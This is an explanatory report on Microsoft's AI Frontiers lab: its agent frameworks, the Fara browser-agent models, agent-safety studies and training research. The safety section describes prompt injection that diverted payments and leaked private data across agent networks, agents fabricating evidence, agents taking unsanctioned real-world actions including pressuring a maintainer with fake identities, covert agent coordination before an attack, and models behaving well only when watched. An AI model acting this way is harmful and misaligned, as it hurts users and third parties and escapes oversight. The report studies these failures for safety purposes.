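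This kind of data helps a small model for two reasons. First, the exercises give it practice in solving problems. A model can learn about uric acid from the original article, but the article contains no problem or worked solution. Web text contains relatively little worked reasoning, so a small model trained on it uses much of its limited capacity on facts. Second, the answers come from a much stronger model, in this case GPT-4, so the small model learns to imitate better work than it could produce alone. The agents can even improve on GPT-4's unaided answers by using search engines and calculators and by revising their drafts.

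Mitra and colleagues acknowledged earlier findings that a model trained on another model's output may pick up its style without its ability. A small model can also store fewer facts than a large one, however well it reasons.

To test the data, they used it to train Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters from the French company Mistral. The trained model scored 54% higher than Mistral's own instruction-following version on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 19% higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. These appear to be relative gains, so a 54% gain would raise a score of 50 to 77. Both versions started from the same base model, so the difference in scores came from the extra training. But they were trained on different datasets, which may also have differed greatly in size, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the agents' method. The scores are now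 dated, and by 2025 the lab was building on newer base models.

The lab's role in Microsoft's small Phi models is less clear. Microsoft Research's notice about the move lists the whole "Phi family" among the things AI Frontiers had shipped, but Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 came out in June and September 2023, before the lab existed. The evidence is strongest for Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft's *Behind the breakthroughs* lists among the projects of Ahmed Awadallah, a senior researcher on AutoGen, AgentInstruct and Magentic-One. Phi-4-mini more likely came from another team. Its technical report has dozens of authors, none of whom appear on the *Fara-1.5* paper, although that paper lists only part of the lab. The notice does not separate the lab's share of the other Phi models from anyone else's.

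### Fara-7B

In November 2025 the lab combined its work on agents and training data in Fara-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that operates a web browser from screenshots. The lab built the model on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that accepts images as well as text (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, *Fara-7B*, 2025).

At each step, Fara-7B receives the user's request, the three latest screenshots, the current web address and a record of what it has done so far. It writes a sentence or two of reasoning and then a single action, such as a click at a point 482 pixels across and 314 down. The surrounding program performs the action and takes a new screenshot for the next step. The model can also type, scroll, search the web, or store a fact such as a price for later. It does not use a page's accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons and text that screen readers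 use. Many earlier agents relied on these trees, but websites often maintain them badly.

A model needs many examples to learn this, but there is no large public collection of people's clicks as there is of text on the web. The team therefore built FaraGen, a system that makes examples in three stages. For about two thirds of the tasks, an agent explored a randomly chosen website and worked out what a visitor might do there. Most of the other tasks started from pages the team had selected. For example, a page about a film could lead to a request for two tickets.

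A version of Magentic-One then attempted each task on the live site. Its WebSurfer used the accessibility tree and clicked on labeled elements. The team converted each label into the coordinates of the element's center, so that Fara-7B would learn to work from pixels alone, without the tree or the labels. Many attempts failed. Only 3% of attempts at flight tasks ended in a verified success, or 11% when the team ran the browsers through Browserbase, a hosting service.

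In the last stage, three checkers, each a language model with its own instructions, reviewed the completed attempts. One checked whether the actions and final response matched the request, another awarded points for parts of the task and required 80% of them to pass, and the third looked for evidence in the screenshots. FaraGen produced 145,603 successful attempts for roughly $1 each, containing about a million steps in total.

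The checkers agreed with human reviewers 83.3% of the time. They passed 16.7% of the attempts that people considered failures and rejected 18.4% of those that people considered successes, which means they passed the other 81.6%. The share of bad examples in the training data therefore depends on how hard the tasks were:

bad share = (failures × 0.167) ÷ (failures × 0.167 + successes × 0.816).

If half of the attempts really succeeded, 17% of the examples that passed would be bad. If only a fifth succeeded, as might happen with flights, 45% would be bad. These figures assume the same error rates for every kind of task, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but they show why accurate checking matters so much for difficult tasks.

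Awadallah and colleagues compared Fara-7B with another small model, UI-TARS, and two OpenAI systems. The GPT-5 system had the advantage of labeled page elements. WebVoyager is a set of tasks on well-known websites. WebTailBench, the lab's own benchmark, has 609 tasks, such as comparing prices and applying for jobs.

| System | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench | Cost per WebVoyager task |
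|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 38.4% | $0.025 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 66.4% | 31.3% | 19.5% | $0.082 |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.9% | 42.9% | 25.7% | $0.913 |
| GPT-5 with labeled elements | 90.6% | 57.7% | 60.4% | $0.316 |

Fara-7B's most impressive result is its low cost, about 3 cents per successful WebVoyager task compared with 35 cents for GPT-5. These figures are the cost of a task divided by the success rate. But a failed booking also wastes the user's time, so GPT-5 could easily be the better buy for someone who values an hour at more than a few dollars.

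The success rates call for more caution because language models did the scoring. When Browserbase had people check Fara-7B's WebVoyager attempts, its score fell to 62%, and the other models' scores fell too. The lab also scored WebTailBench with the same checking system it had used to choose Fara-7B's training examples. A model trained on examples that system approved may score well on it without being better at the tasks. Fara-7B beat OpenAI's computer-use model comfortably on WebTailBench but lost to it on Online-Mind2Web, whose scoring method came from outside the lab.

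### The 2026 models and MagenticLite

Fara-7B's training data didn't show what happens after a user logs in or pays, because FaraGen stopped before any step that was hard to reverse. For Fara-7B's successor, Fara1.5, the lab built six working imitations of websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. A coding agent wrote each one from recordings of people using a real site, and human reviewers sent it back for corrections, usually three to five times.

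The imitation sites also made it easier to check whether a task was done correctly. If the task is to move a meeting to Thursday, the team can compare the calendar's database before and after to see whether that meeting, and nothing else, changed. A checker looking only at screenshots could miss an accidental deletion on another page.

Training a model on copies of websites seems to improve its performance on the real ones. Awadallah and colleagues copied four sites from WebVoyager, trained a model on the copies and tested it on the originals. It completed 83.4% of the tasks, compared with 73.4% for a model that hadn't trained on the copies. The second model also had less training overall, which could explain some of the difference.

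Fara1.5 comes in sizes of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 63.4% on Online-Mind2Web, nearly twice Fara-7B's result, and the largest scored 72.3%. Microsoft Research's announcement, *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, reported more than 90% for the largest model on the same benchmark. The lower figure is more believable because it is the average of three runs, and the GPT-5.4 agent that produced the training examples scored only 83.4%.

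Training these models took little computing power by the standards of the field. The nine-billion-parameter version used 32 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about four days, or 128 chip-days. Pretraining a model of that size from nothing on 10 trillion tokens, at the chip speed assumed in the previous section, would take

6 × (9 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.35 × 10⁹ seconds on one chip,

or about 15,600 chip-days. Even on chips twice as fast, that is around 60 times what the lab used. (The lab's figure leaves out the cost of generating the examples.) AI Frontiers could afford this kind of project because Alibaba had already paid for the expensive part. Langford's group had no such shortcut when it wanted to test a new way of pretraining.

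The lab released Fara1.5 in May 2026 as part of MagenticLite, an experimental application that works with a browser and the files on a user's computer. MagenticLite replaced Magentic-UI, a 2025 program that let people watch an agent work, take over the browser and approve important steps. The new version keeps those controls and runs its agents in a sandbox isolated from the rest of the computer.

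A second small model, MagenticBrain, does the planning. It has 14 billion parameters and also comes from the Qwen family. If a user wants an expense form filled in from a folder of receipts, MagenticBrain can read the files, write code to add up the amounts and hand the web form to Fara1.5. When Fara1.5 returns its result, MagenticBrain continues with any remaining steps. The software around the two models summarizes earlier steps because small models perform worse as their input grows.

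So the lab went back to dividing up the work only months after a single GPT-5.4 agent had made its older team of agents unnecessary. The two decisions are consistent because weaker models gain more from narrow jobs, as in the AutoGen safety test. Microsoft Research described MagenticLite as a bet that an agent's ability depends on using tools well and not on knowledge alone. But the announcement included no benchmark score for MagenticBrain, so the planning half of the bet is hard to judge.

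Small models remain well behind the best large ones. *CUA-Lite* (October 2026) compares models on desktop, browser and mobile tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 clearly outperformed UI-Venus-2, a specialist model with about as many parameters as the middle version of Fara1.5, on all of them. The main arguments for small models are now cost and privacy, since a model that runs on a laptop does not have to send screenshots of a bank account to a data center.

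### What reached Microsoft's products

The evidence of practical use is strongest for AutoGen. In the *AutoGen Update*, Microsoft said it had used AutoGen and Semantic Kernel in many of its research and production systems, but did not name the systems. Agent Framework, which is now out of preview, took over AutoGen's methods for group chat, debate and reflection, according to InfoQ (2025). Microsoft also lists "Magentic", which descends from the lab's 2024 design, among the ways the framework can coordinate agents.

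The small models got as far as the catalog of Foundry, Microsoft's service for developers who build with AI. Microsoft began offering Phi models to customers there in 2024, according to Microsoft Research's *Fara-7B* announcement. Fara-7B was also available there under a license that permits commercial use, but Yash Lara, who worked on the model, told VentureBeat that it was not ready for production and was better suited to experiments. Microsoft also described Fara1.5 and MagenticLite as research releases. Awadallah and colleagues thanked six members of the team behind Edge, Microsoft's browser, for helping to improve Fara1.5. This suggests that a product group was interested, but not that Edge has adopted the model.

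AgentInstruct is a method for making data, so any influence it had on products would be hard to see from outside.

AI Frontiers had a way to get its software used, but only a partial one for its small models. Neither depended on the people who train Microsoft's largest models, whereas Langford's model designs did. Microsoft adopted AutoGen's ideas after they had proved popular with outside developers. The lab's record therefore supports Langford's complaint about model design, but the complaint doesn't describe all of the lab's work.

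The Fara models would also have been awkward for Microsoft AI to adopt as they were, because the division wants to be self-sufficient and Fara was built from an Alibaba model and trained using OpenAI's. The imitation websites and the checking system are more useful to the division, since it could use them to train one of Microsoft's own models.

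## What did the group learn about the safety of agents?

In 2025 and 2026, AI Frontiers published several studies of what goes wrong when people let agents act for them. Some looked at agents working alone, but most tested how agents behave toward each other.

### Agents that carry on regardless

Agents that operate a computer often pursue unsafe or impossible goals. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) called this tendency "blind goal-directedness" and wrote 90 tasks to measure it. The nine authors listed four affiliations, but some, including Vidhisha Balachandran and Vibhav Vineet, very probably belonged to the lab.

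The tasks contain three kinds of trap. In some, the agent has to notice something about the situation. For example, a user might ask it to publish a folder of holiday photos, one of which shows a passport. Others are ambiguous, like a request to delete "the old budget" when the folder holds two. The rest are contradictory or impossible, and the agent should stop and say so.

Shayegani and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and used language models to judge the results. On average, the agents went ahead blindly 80.8% of the time. The judges agreed with people in 93.75% of cases, so even if every disagreement were a false alarm, the true figure would be about 75%.

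Every task in the benchmark contained a trap, so the failure rate of four in five is not an estimate of how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use. If one real request in 500 contained a trap, an agent with this failure rate would mishandle about 1,600 requests in every million. Real traps could be far more or less common than that, and a benchmark cannot measure how common they are.

Later models may still have this problem. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quoted a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so the report is poor evidence about new models in general. But it suggests that greater ability can make the same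 fault more dangerous. One agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, but a weaker agent might not have been able to attempt this.

### A market run by agents

Shopping adds another difficulty, because the agent has to deal with someone whose interests differ from its user's. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market. The larger version had 100 invented customers and 300 invented businesses, each represented by an agent.

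A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. One customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The search returned only names and descriptions, so the agent had to ask the restaurants about the rest.

Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase with the formula

customer's gain = value × fit − price,

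where fit is 1 if the business supplied everything the customer wanted and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a $10 plate at the right restaurant gains the customer $12, while the same plate at a restaurant without music loses $10. An agent that orders without asking about the music needs a better than 45% chance of being right to make the purchase worthwhile.

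With ordinary search, the commercial models did better than a shopper who simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. These models could evidently ask sensible questions and act on the answers when they didn't have to find the restaurants themselves.

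When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspected that long lists led agents to contact unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers then arrived early.

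The agents tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors (60% against 13.3%). This habit doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good, but it does if a better one is on its way. In a real market, it would reward businesses for replying quickly instead of charging less.

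Some businesses in the simulation also tried to trick customers' agents with fake awards, scare stories about competitors or instructions hidden in their descriptions. With GPT-4o and two small open models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, was almost immune to these tricks, but it still had another weakness. In some tests, it took the first offer every time.

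Bansal and colleagues acknowledged that neither side of their simulated market learned from past dealings. In a real market, a restaurant that lied about its awards would collect bad reviews, and a platform could make agents wait a minute and compare several offers. Businesses would adapt too, perhaps by quickly sending everyone an offer. The results are therefore better evidence about the agents than about how a real market would behave, and the models tested are all now more than a year old.

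### Completing a deal and getting a good one

An agent that resists familiar tricks may still fall for strange ones. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, reduced the market to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller has 10 beans, each worth $4 to it, and the buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off. The seller's position is

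cash + $4 × beans left,

which starts at $40. Selling five beans at $6 raises it to $50, but selling all 10 at $3 lowers it to $30.

When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds, every deal fell between $4 and $8. The researchers then had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining ploys, many of them absurd, such as citing an imaginary treaty on coffee prices. GPT-5 sometimes sold below cost when buyers used these ploys. Huang and colleagues offered the plausible hypothesis that safety training concentrates on tricks that work on people, so a claim no human seller would believe can still work on the model.

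An agent can also serve its user badly without losing money. A buyer's agent that pays $7.90 for a bean completes the purchase, but its user gets only 10 cents of the $4 that the two sides had to divide. AI Frontiers' SocialReasoning-Bench (2026) tests for this kind of failure with calendar and marketplace tasks. In a calendar task, an agent would fail this way by accepting a 5 p.m. meeting when the user was free at 10 a.m. and would have much preferred that time.

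*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which uses both kinds of task to train small models, traces the failure to openness and eagerness to agree. People usually like these habits in an assistant, but they make an agent predictable and easy to exploit when it represents someone. For example, an agent that tells a seller the most its user would pay will probably get a worse price.

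By spring 2026, newer models still had this problem. Huang and colleagues noted that GPT-5.4 had shown a similar weakness on SRbench, presumably the same benchmark, when the other side was adversarial. Training agents to bargain harder could help, but developers would have to make sure the agents did not also learn to lie.

### Why safe agents can fail together

Testing agents one at a time misses some failures. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks that researchers staged on an internal platform where more than 100 agents each represented a person. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class. They became active every few minutes to post on a forum, message each other, arrange meetings or trade, and had been interacting for weeks before the tests.

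In one test, the researchers sent a harmful message to a single agent, and it eventually reached all six agents in the test group. Each one gave away private data and passed the message on. This continued for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit limits on their activity. In another test, a false accusation drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting evidence. Agents that tried to check a claim sometimes asked accounts that the attacker controlled. Attacks were also hard to trace to their source from any one agent's point of view.

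A message's spread depends on how many agents each one contacts, as well as on how each behaves. Suppose every agent that obeys a harmful message sends it to five others, and each recipient obeys it 30% of the time. On average, each affected agent then affects

5 × 0.3 = 1.5

others, and the message keeps spreading. Someone testing a single agent would see it refuse 70% of the time and might think that fairly reassuring. If 40% of the agents learned always to refuse, the figure would drop to 0.9 and the message would eventually die out. Microsoft Research saw early signs of this sort of protection, because a small fraction of the agents adopted security habits that limited how far attacks spread.

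Microsoft Research also wrote that none of these failures would show up in tests of isolated agents. That is clearly true of the false accusation, which needed many agents, but less true of the relayed message, because a tester could send it to one agent and see whether the agent obeys.

The platform was closer to real use than the simulated market, since its agents had long histories and acted for actual people. But it was sealed off from the outside world, and the attackers were researchers who knew it well. The study is good evidence that these failures can happen, but it gives little indication of how often they would. Huang and colleagues later wrote that single messages had spread through more than 100 agents, but they seem to have confused the size of the platform with the size of the test, which involved six agents. They also noted that models as capable as GPT-5 had struggled there,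 so the failures were not due only to the older models.

Agents can cause harm together without an outside attacker. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Langford's proposals

Langford's last post before his farewell, *Curbing AI with Flight Recorders, Brainwash Entrapment Tests, and 3rd Party Evaluation*, was about controlling AI. The three measures in the title resemble the record-keeping, sting operations and outside audits that societies already use to restrain companies and governments.

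That fits a view Langford had held for some time. He wrote *An AI Miracle Malcontent* after the release of GPT-4 and published it on the same blog as *Headroom for AI development*. In it, he doubted that a superintelligence would suddenly take over the world and worried more about concentrations of power without oversight. He argued that people already have experience restraining organizations more capable than any individual, and could start with those methods and improve them.

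A flight recorder for AI would presumably log a system's inputs, outputs and actions where the system could not alter the record. This would help investigators reconstruct an accident, including one that passed through a chain of agents. It would not prevent the accident, although a system that could recognize the risk of discovery might behave better.

Someone also has to read the record. After the Hugging Face attack, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 agent transcripts to examine, many millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reported that METR spent roughly $400,000 on using AI to analyze them and still had doubts about whether the AI's account was right. The New York group's own latent feedback design also allows a model to carry reasoning forward in its hidden states, which a recorder that stores only text would miss.

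An entrapment test gives a system an apparent opportunity to misbehave and checks whether it does. It could catch a system that behaves well only when it expects someone to be watching, which the lab's benchmarks were not built to do. But a capable model may recognize the trap. "Brainwash" probably refers to changing what the system believes or remembers so that it mistakes the test for a real situation. It could also mean looking for a system that someone has trained to serve a hidden purpose, but the first reading fits "entrapment" better.

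In third-party evaluation, people outside the company test its systems or check its claims about them. They could catch a developer that ignores or plays down a known problem, but they are less likely to find a danger that nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for an outsider to verify, and a good benchmark score may only mean that the model learned to game the benchmark in training.

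### The safety work after the move

Microsoft Research's notice about the move lists agent red teaming, benchmarking and safety research among the lab's achievements. It describes the future work at Microsoft AI as "agentic and model research" and does not mention safety separately. That could mean safety is now a lower priority, but it could easily be loose wording. The same page still lists the robustness of agents as one of the lab's three research areas, and people who build agents can hardly avoid studying how they fail. Langford did not discuss the safety work in his farewell.

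A few months without a new study would mean little. Six months passed between the *Magentic Marketplace* paper and the network study, while the lab was still in Microsoft Research. By early December 2026, the lab had been in Microsoft AI for only about three months.

The move could help the safety researchers, because they now work alongside people who train models and could fix the weaknesses the researchers find. A division that sells agents has good commercial reasons to learn about failures before its customers do, but less reason to publish them, especially when they concern its own products. When the lab compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba in the marketplace study, it had no competing frontier model of its own to protect. If the same researchers now test Microsoft's MAI models, their work may be just as careful, but it will not be the third-party evaluation that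 Langford wanted.

Outsiders can continue some of the research whatever Microsoft AI decides. The marketplace software is open source, and *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* has already used tasks from the lab's benchmark to train small models.

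## What was the New York group trying to change in how models learn?

While most of AI Frontiers built agents, the New York group worked on the models themselves. In his farewell post, Langford names three of the group's projects: a training method called Next-Latent Prediction, an optimizer called Dion3, and the full-bandwidth transformer, which uses latent feedback.

*Headroom for AI development* gives the reasoning behind this work. Besides speech recognition, it cites other fields in which a newer design overtook the favored one. Support vector machines, an older method of classifying data, lost out to deep learning, and convolutional networks lost ground to transformers. The same could happen to today's language models, although Langford expected later designs to build on the transformer.

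Langford based his optimism partly on animals. The Portia spider has a brain a million times smaller than a person's, yet it can plan a route to its prey and follow it for up to an hour. He estimated that about 100 million numbers could represent the connections in its brain, a tenth as many as in a billion-parameter model. A squirrel can find a nut it buried months earlier. By then it has seen the equivalent of billions of tokens, far more than a transformer could easily keep in its input.

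One objection to Langford's comparison between children and language models is that evolution has already done much of a child's learning. From the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees, Langford estimated that at most 3.5 million bits of DNA encode inherited language ability. That is about 440 kilobytes, which is far too little to replace what a language model stores in its parameters but easily enough to hold a better learning rule. Evolution may therefore still explain the child's advantage. This would hardly weaken Langford's argument, since he was looking for a better learning rule.

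The animals show that better designs are possible, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce them, and it is unclear how long researchers would take to find one.

In the essay, Langford was also somewhat skeptical of agents. Many developers put a model inside a larger program that handles memory and planning, and he saw this as a tacit admission that the model cannot do those things well. Magentic-One, which came from his own lab and uses written ledgers, is a good example. He thought training one system to do the whole job would be harder but might eventually work better, as it had in speech and vision.

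### Why good predictions don't require a good map

A transformer can predict the next token very well without keeping track of the situation the tokens describe. For example, a model might read a taxi's turns in a town of one-way streets. At corners A and B, a taxi can go north or east, and drivers choose each direction equally often. Going east from A leads to corner C, where the only way out is north, while going east from B leads to corner D, where the only way out is east.

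The correct prediction at A and B is the same, 50% north and 50% east, so ordinary training lets the model have the same hidden state at both. The model can still predict the following turn correctly, because attention gives it access to every earlier turn. When the taxi reaches C or D, the model can work out the position again from the beginning, so it never has to carry a position forward.

This can go wrong when a trip is unlike those in the training data, because the model may have learned shortcuts that work on familiar routes but fail after an unexpected detour. A recurrent network, an older design, doesn't have the same tendency to learn shortcuts because it has to compress all the text so far into one fixed-size state, which it updates at each token. But it processes tokens one after another, whereas a transformer can train on all the tokens in a text at once.

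Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to get the recurrent network's habit without its slowness. Jayden Teoh did the work as an intern at Microsoft Research, and Langford was one of his nine co-authors. They wanted each hidden state to be a "belief state", which means that

P(future tokens | hidden state) = P(future tokens | all tokens so far).

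In other words, someone who knew only the hidden state could predict the rest of the text as well as someone who had read everything up to that point. The shared state at A and B fails this test because it does not determine what happens after the taxi turns east.

### The next-latent objective

Next-Latent Prediction, or NextLat, adds a small network during training. ("Latent" here means much the same as "hidden".) The small network receives the current hidden state and the actual next token, and has to predict the transformer's next hidden state. The total loss is

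next-token loss + a × (hidden-state error) + b × (probability error),

where a and b are weights, usually set to 1.

The hidden-state error measures how far each number in the predicted state is from the matching number in the real one. A difference of e gives an error of e²/2 if |e| is smaller than 1, and |e| − ½ otherwise. Suppose the hidden state is a single number, equal to 1 at corner C and 3 at corner D. If A and B share a hidden state, the small network receives that state plus "east" in both cases, so it must make the same prediction. The best prediction is 2, which is off by 1 each time and gives an error of 0.5. The transformer can remove this error by giving A and B different hidden states, which then record which corner the taxi is at.

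Training could also reduce the error by moving the states for C and D closer together, which would make them easier to predict but less useful. To prevent this, Teoh and colleagues treat the real next state as fixed when they calculate the adjustments.

The probability error measures how much the predicted state's token probabilities differ from the real state's. At C, the real state gives north a probability of 100%. If the predicted state gives it only 80%, the error is ln(1 ÷ 0.8), or 0.22.

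Teoh and colleagues proved that if a model predicts both the next token and the next hidden state perfectly, every hidden state is a belief state. The model can predict the next token from the hidden state, use the two together to predict the next hidden state, and repeat this to the end of the text. The proof guarantees that the hidden state contains enough information to do this, but not that it leaves out everything else, so a state that stored every past turn would also qualify. In practice, the state's fixed size limits how much it can store.

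The small network can also predict several steps ahead by using its own output as its next input. After training, users can discard it and run the transformer as usual.

### Results on maps, puzzles and text

The taxi example is close to a real experiment in which Teoh and colleagues trained models with 88 million parameters on 91 million random trips through Manhattan, or 4.7 billion tokens. Every model always chose a legal next turn on familiar kinds of trip. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from each model's routes, the ordinary model's map contained many streets that do not exist. NextLat's map had fewer errors, and most were local.

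They also compared NextLat with multi-token prediction, an existing method that trains a model to predict several future tokens at once.

| Test | Ordinary training | Multi-token prediction | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid taxi routes between new pairs of places | 97.0% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| Valid routes with frequent random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Number puzzles, trained one step further ahead | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
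| Number puzzles, trained eight steps further ahead | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Average on language tests | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |

On the map, NextLat clearly beat ordinary training but was only slightly better than multi-token prediction, so much of the gain may come from predicting further ahead by any method. NextLat's map was also far from perfect. A model with a perfect map would always continue two routes identically when they led to the same corner and had the same destination. NextLat did so in 71% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary training.

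The number puzzles are stronger evidence for predicting hidden states in particular. A model might have to reach 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, which it could do by computing 90 × 8 = 720, 50 − 20 = 30 and 720 ÷ 30 = 24. A careless first step can make it impossible to reach 24. With training only one step further ahead, NextLat beat multi-token prediction by more than 15 points. Accuracy reached 50.7% with the hidden-state error alone and 38.2% with the probability error alone.

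In another puzzle, the model has to find the path from the center of a graph to the end of one of its several arms. Only the first move is hard, because the model can then follow the connections without planning. NextLat solved nearly all of these puzzles at three sizes, the largest with seven arms. The Belief State Transformer, an earlier method Langford had helped develop, began to fail at the largest size and took more than three times as long to train on ordinary text.

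In his farewell post, Langford wrote that NextLat "enables extrapolation". He may have had in mind a test in which a model follows a series of shuffles of five objects. Teoh and colleagues trained models on series of 12 shuffles and tested them on series of 36. The transformers failed on the longer series, with or without NextLat. The small network got more than 95% right when it started from the transformer's first hidden state and then ran alone, but ordinary use of NextLat discards this network.

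The results on ordinary text are less impressive. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. NextLat raised average accuracy by 0.39 points, a gain they called modest, and the effect was uneven across tests. It also made the model slightly worse at predicting the next token. Loss rose from 2.353 to 2.387, which raised perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) from 10.52 to 10.88. A team that judges designs by extending loss curves could reasonably reject NextLat because of this increase, even if the method helps with planning.

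NextLat made text generation 2.4 times faster for computer code and 3.3 times faster for books, compared with producing one token at a time. The small network drafts several tokens, and the transformer checks them all at once and keeps those that pass. On text from Wikipedia, an average of 4.59 drafted tokens passed each time. Multi-token prediction, trained to look equally far ahead, sped up generation about 1.7 times. Another rival method did better than NextLat on code when the researchers trained it to look further ahead.

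### How far NextLat has been tested

The largest models in the paper have 1.3 billion parameters. Teoh and colleagues expect that bigger ones will need a more powerful small network, and they don't know whether the probability error or the multi-step training will still be worthwhile. The hidden-state error rose near the end of the language runs, and they could not explain why. The drafts kept improving, so the rise may be harmless, but a team would want to understand it before spending millions of dollars on a run.

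They have since suggested letting the small network see a short window of recent hidden states. It must not see every hidden state, because it could then look up the past instead of relying on a compact summary.

Researchers elsewhere have begun to use NextLat at small scale. Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, added it to models for BabyLM, a contest that limits training data to 10 million or 100 million words. Langford estimates that a child takes in roughly 100 million words in four years, so the contest is a good place to test his ideas. In the 10-million-word category, NextLat improved results on five of seven language-understanding tasks after further training, and the models' predictions matched human reading behavior more closely. A change to the attention mechanism did more for grammar than NextLat did.

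*Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) uses a version of the hidden-state error to improve a system that reasons about images and text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) draws on NextLat among other methods. Teoh and colleagues also point to work by Akarsh Kumar and Phillip Isola, who used the same idea to train recurrent networks. This is a respectable response to a paper that first appeared in November 2025, but none of it shows that the method helps models as large as those Microsoft AI trains.

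### What Muon does to an update

Dion3 leaves the model's design alone and changes the optimizer. It builds on Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024.

A transformer keeps most of its parameters in matrices, which are grids of numbers, so each training step produces a matrix of adjustments. For example, in a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the slopes from recent steps might add up to a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). This matrix has a strength of 4 when both inputs rise by the same amount, and 2 when one rises as much as the other falls.

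AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts the size of each entry separately. In this case it would produce something close to (1, 1) and (1, 1), which has a strength of 2 when the inputs rise together and 0 when they move apart. The layer would learn nothing in that step about the difference between its inputs. Muon makes the strengths equal instead. Its update is (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a strength of 1 in both cases. (In practice both optimizers then multiply the result by a step size.)

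Finding every strength exactly would take too long, so Muon uses a shortcut called Newton-Schulz. It first shrinks the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies a formula such as

new strength = (15x − 10x³ + 3x⁵) ÷ 8,

where x is the old strength. A strength of 0.5 becomes 0.79, then 0.98, then almost exactly 1. The computer can do this to all the strengths at once by multiplying matrices, without working out any of them. Muon normally uses five rounds, with coefficients that bring small strengths up faster.

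In small experiments reported in *T-MUON* (2026), the largest of four GPT-2-style models reached a lower (better) perplexity with Muon than with AdamW after one billion tokens, 28.0 compared with 38.1. Muon has also worked at very large scale. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Chinese developers of GLM-5 and the roughly trillion-parameter Kimi K2 both used it.

### Why Muon is expensive

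AdamW updates each parameter separately, so the arithmetic it requires grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Doubling the width and height of a square matrix quadruples the arithmetic for AdamW but multiplies it by eight for Muon, because Muon multiplies whole matrices.

Muon is also harder to use on large models, because engineers split each matrix across several chips. For each Muon update, the chips have to combine the pieces, process the full matrix and send the results back, whereas with AdamW each chip can update its own piece. For a seven-billion-parameter model on four chips, Amsel and colleagues found that a Muon update took 26 times as long as an AdamW update.

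*Dion* (2025), the group's first paper on the problem, estimated that a version of Muon that did not divide the work among chips would add more than 278 days of optimizer computation to a training run the size of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024. Later versions of Muon divide the work better, and the makers of Kimi K2 trained their model successfully without Dion. That model consists mostly of small matrices, and the way they split it across chips happened to suit Muon, but this may not be true of other developers' models.

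### From Dion to Dion3

The original Dion replaced the matrix of adjustments with a simpler approximation and processed only that, so no chip had to hold the whole matrix. It beat Muon in its own tests, but finding the approximation complicated the software.

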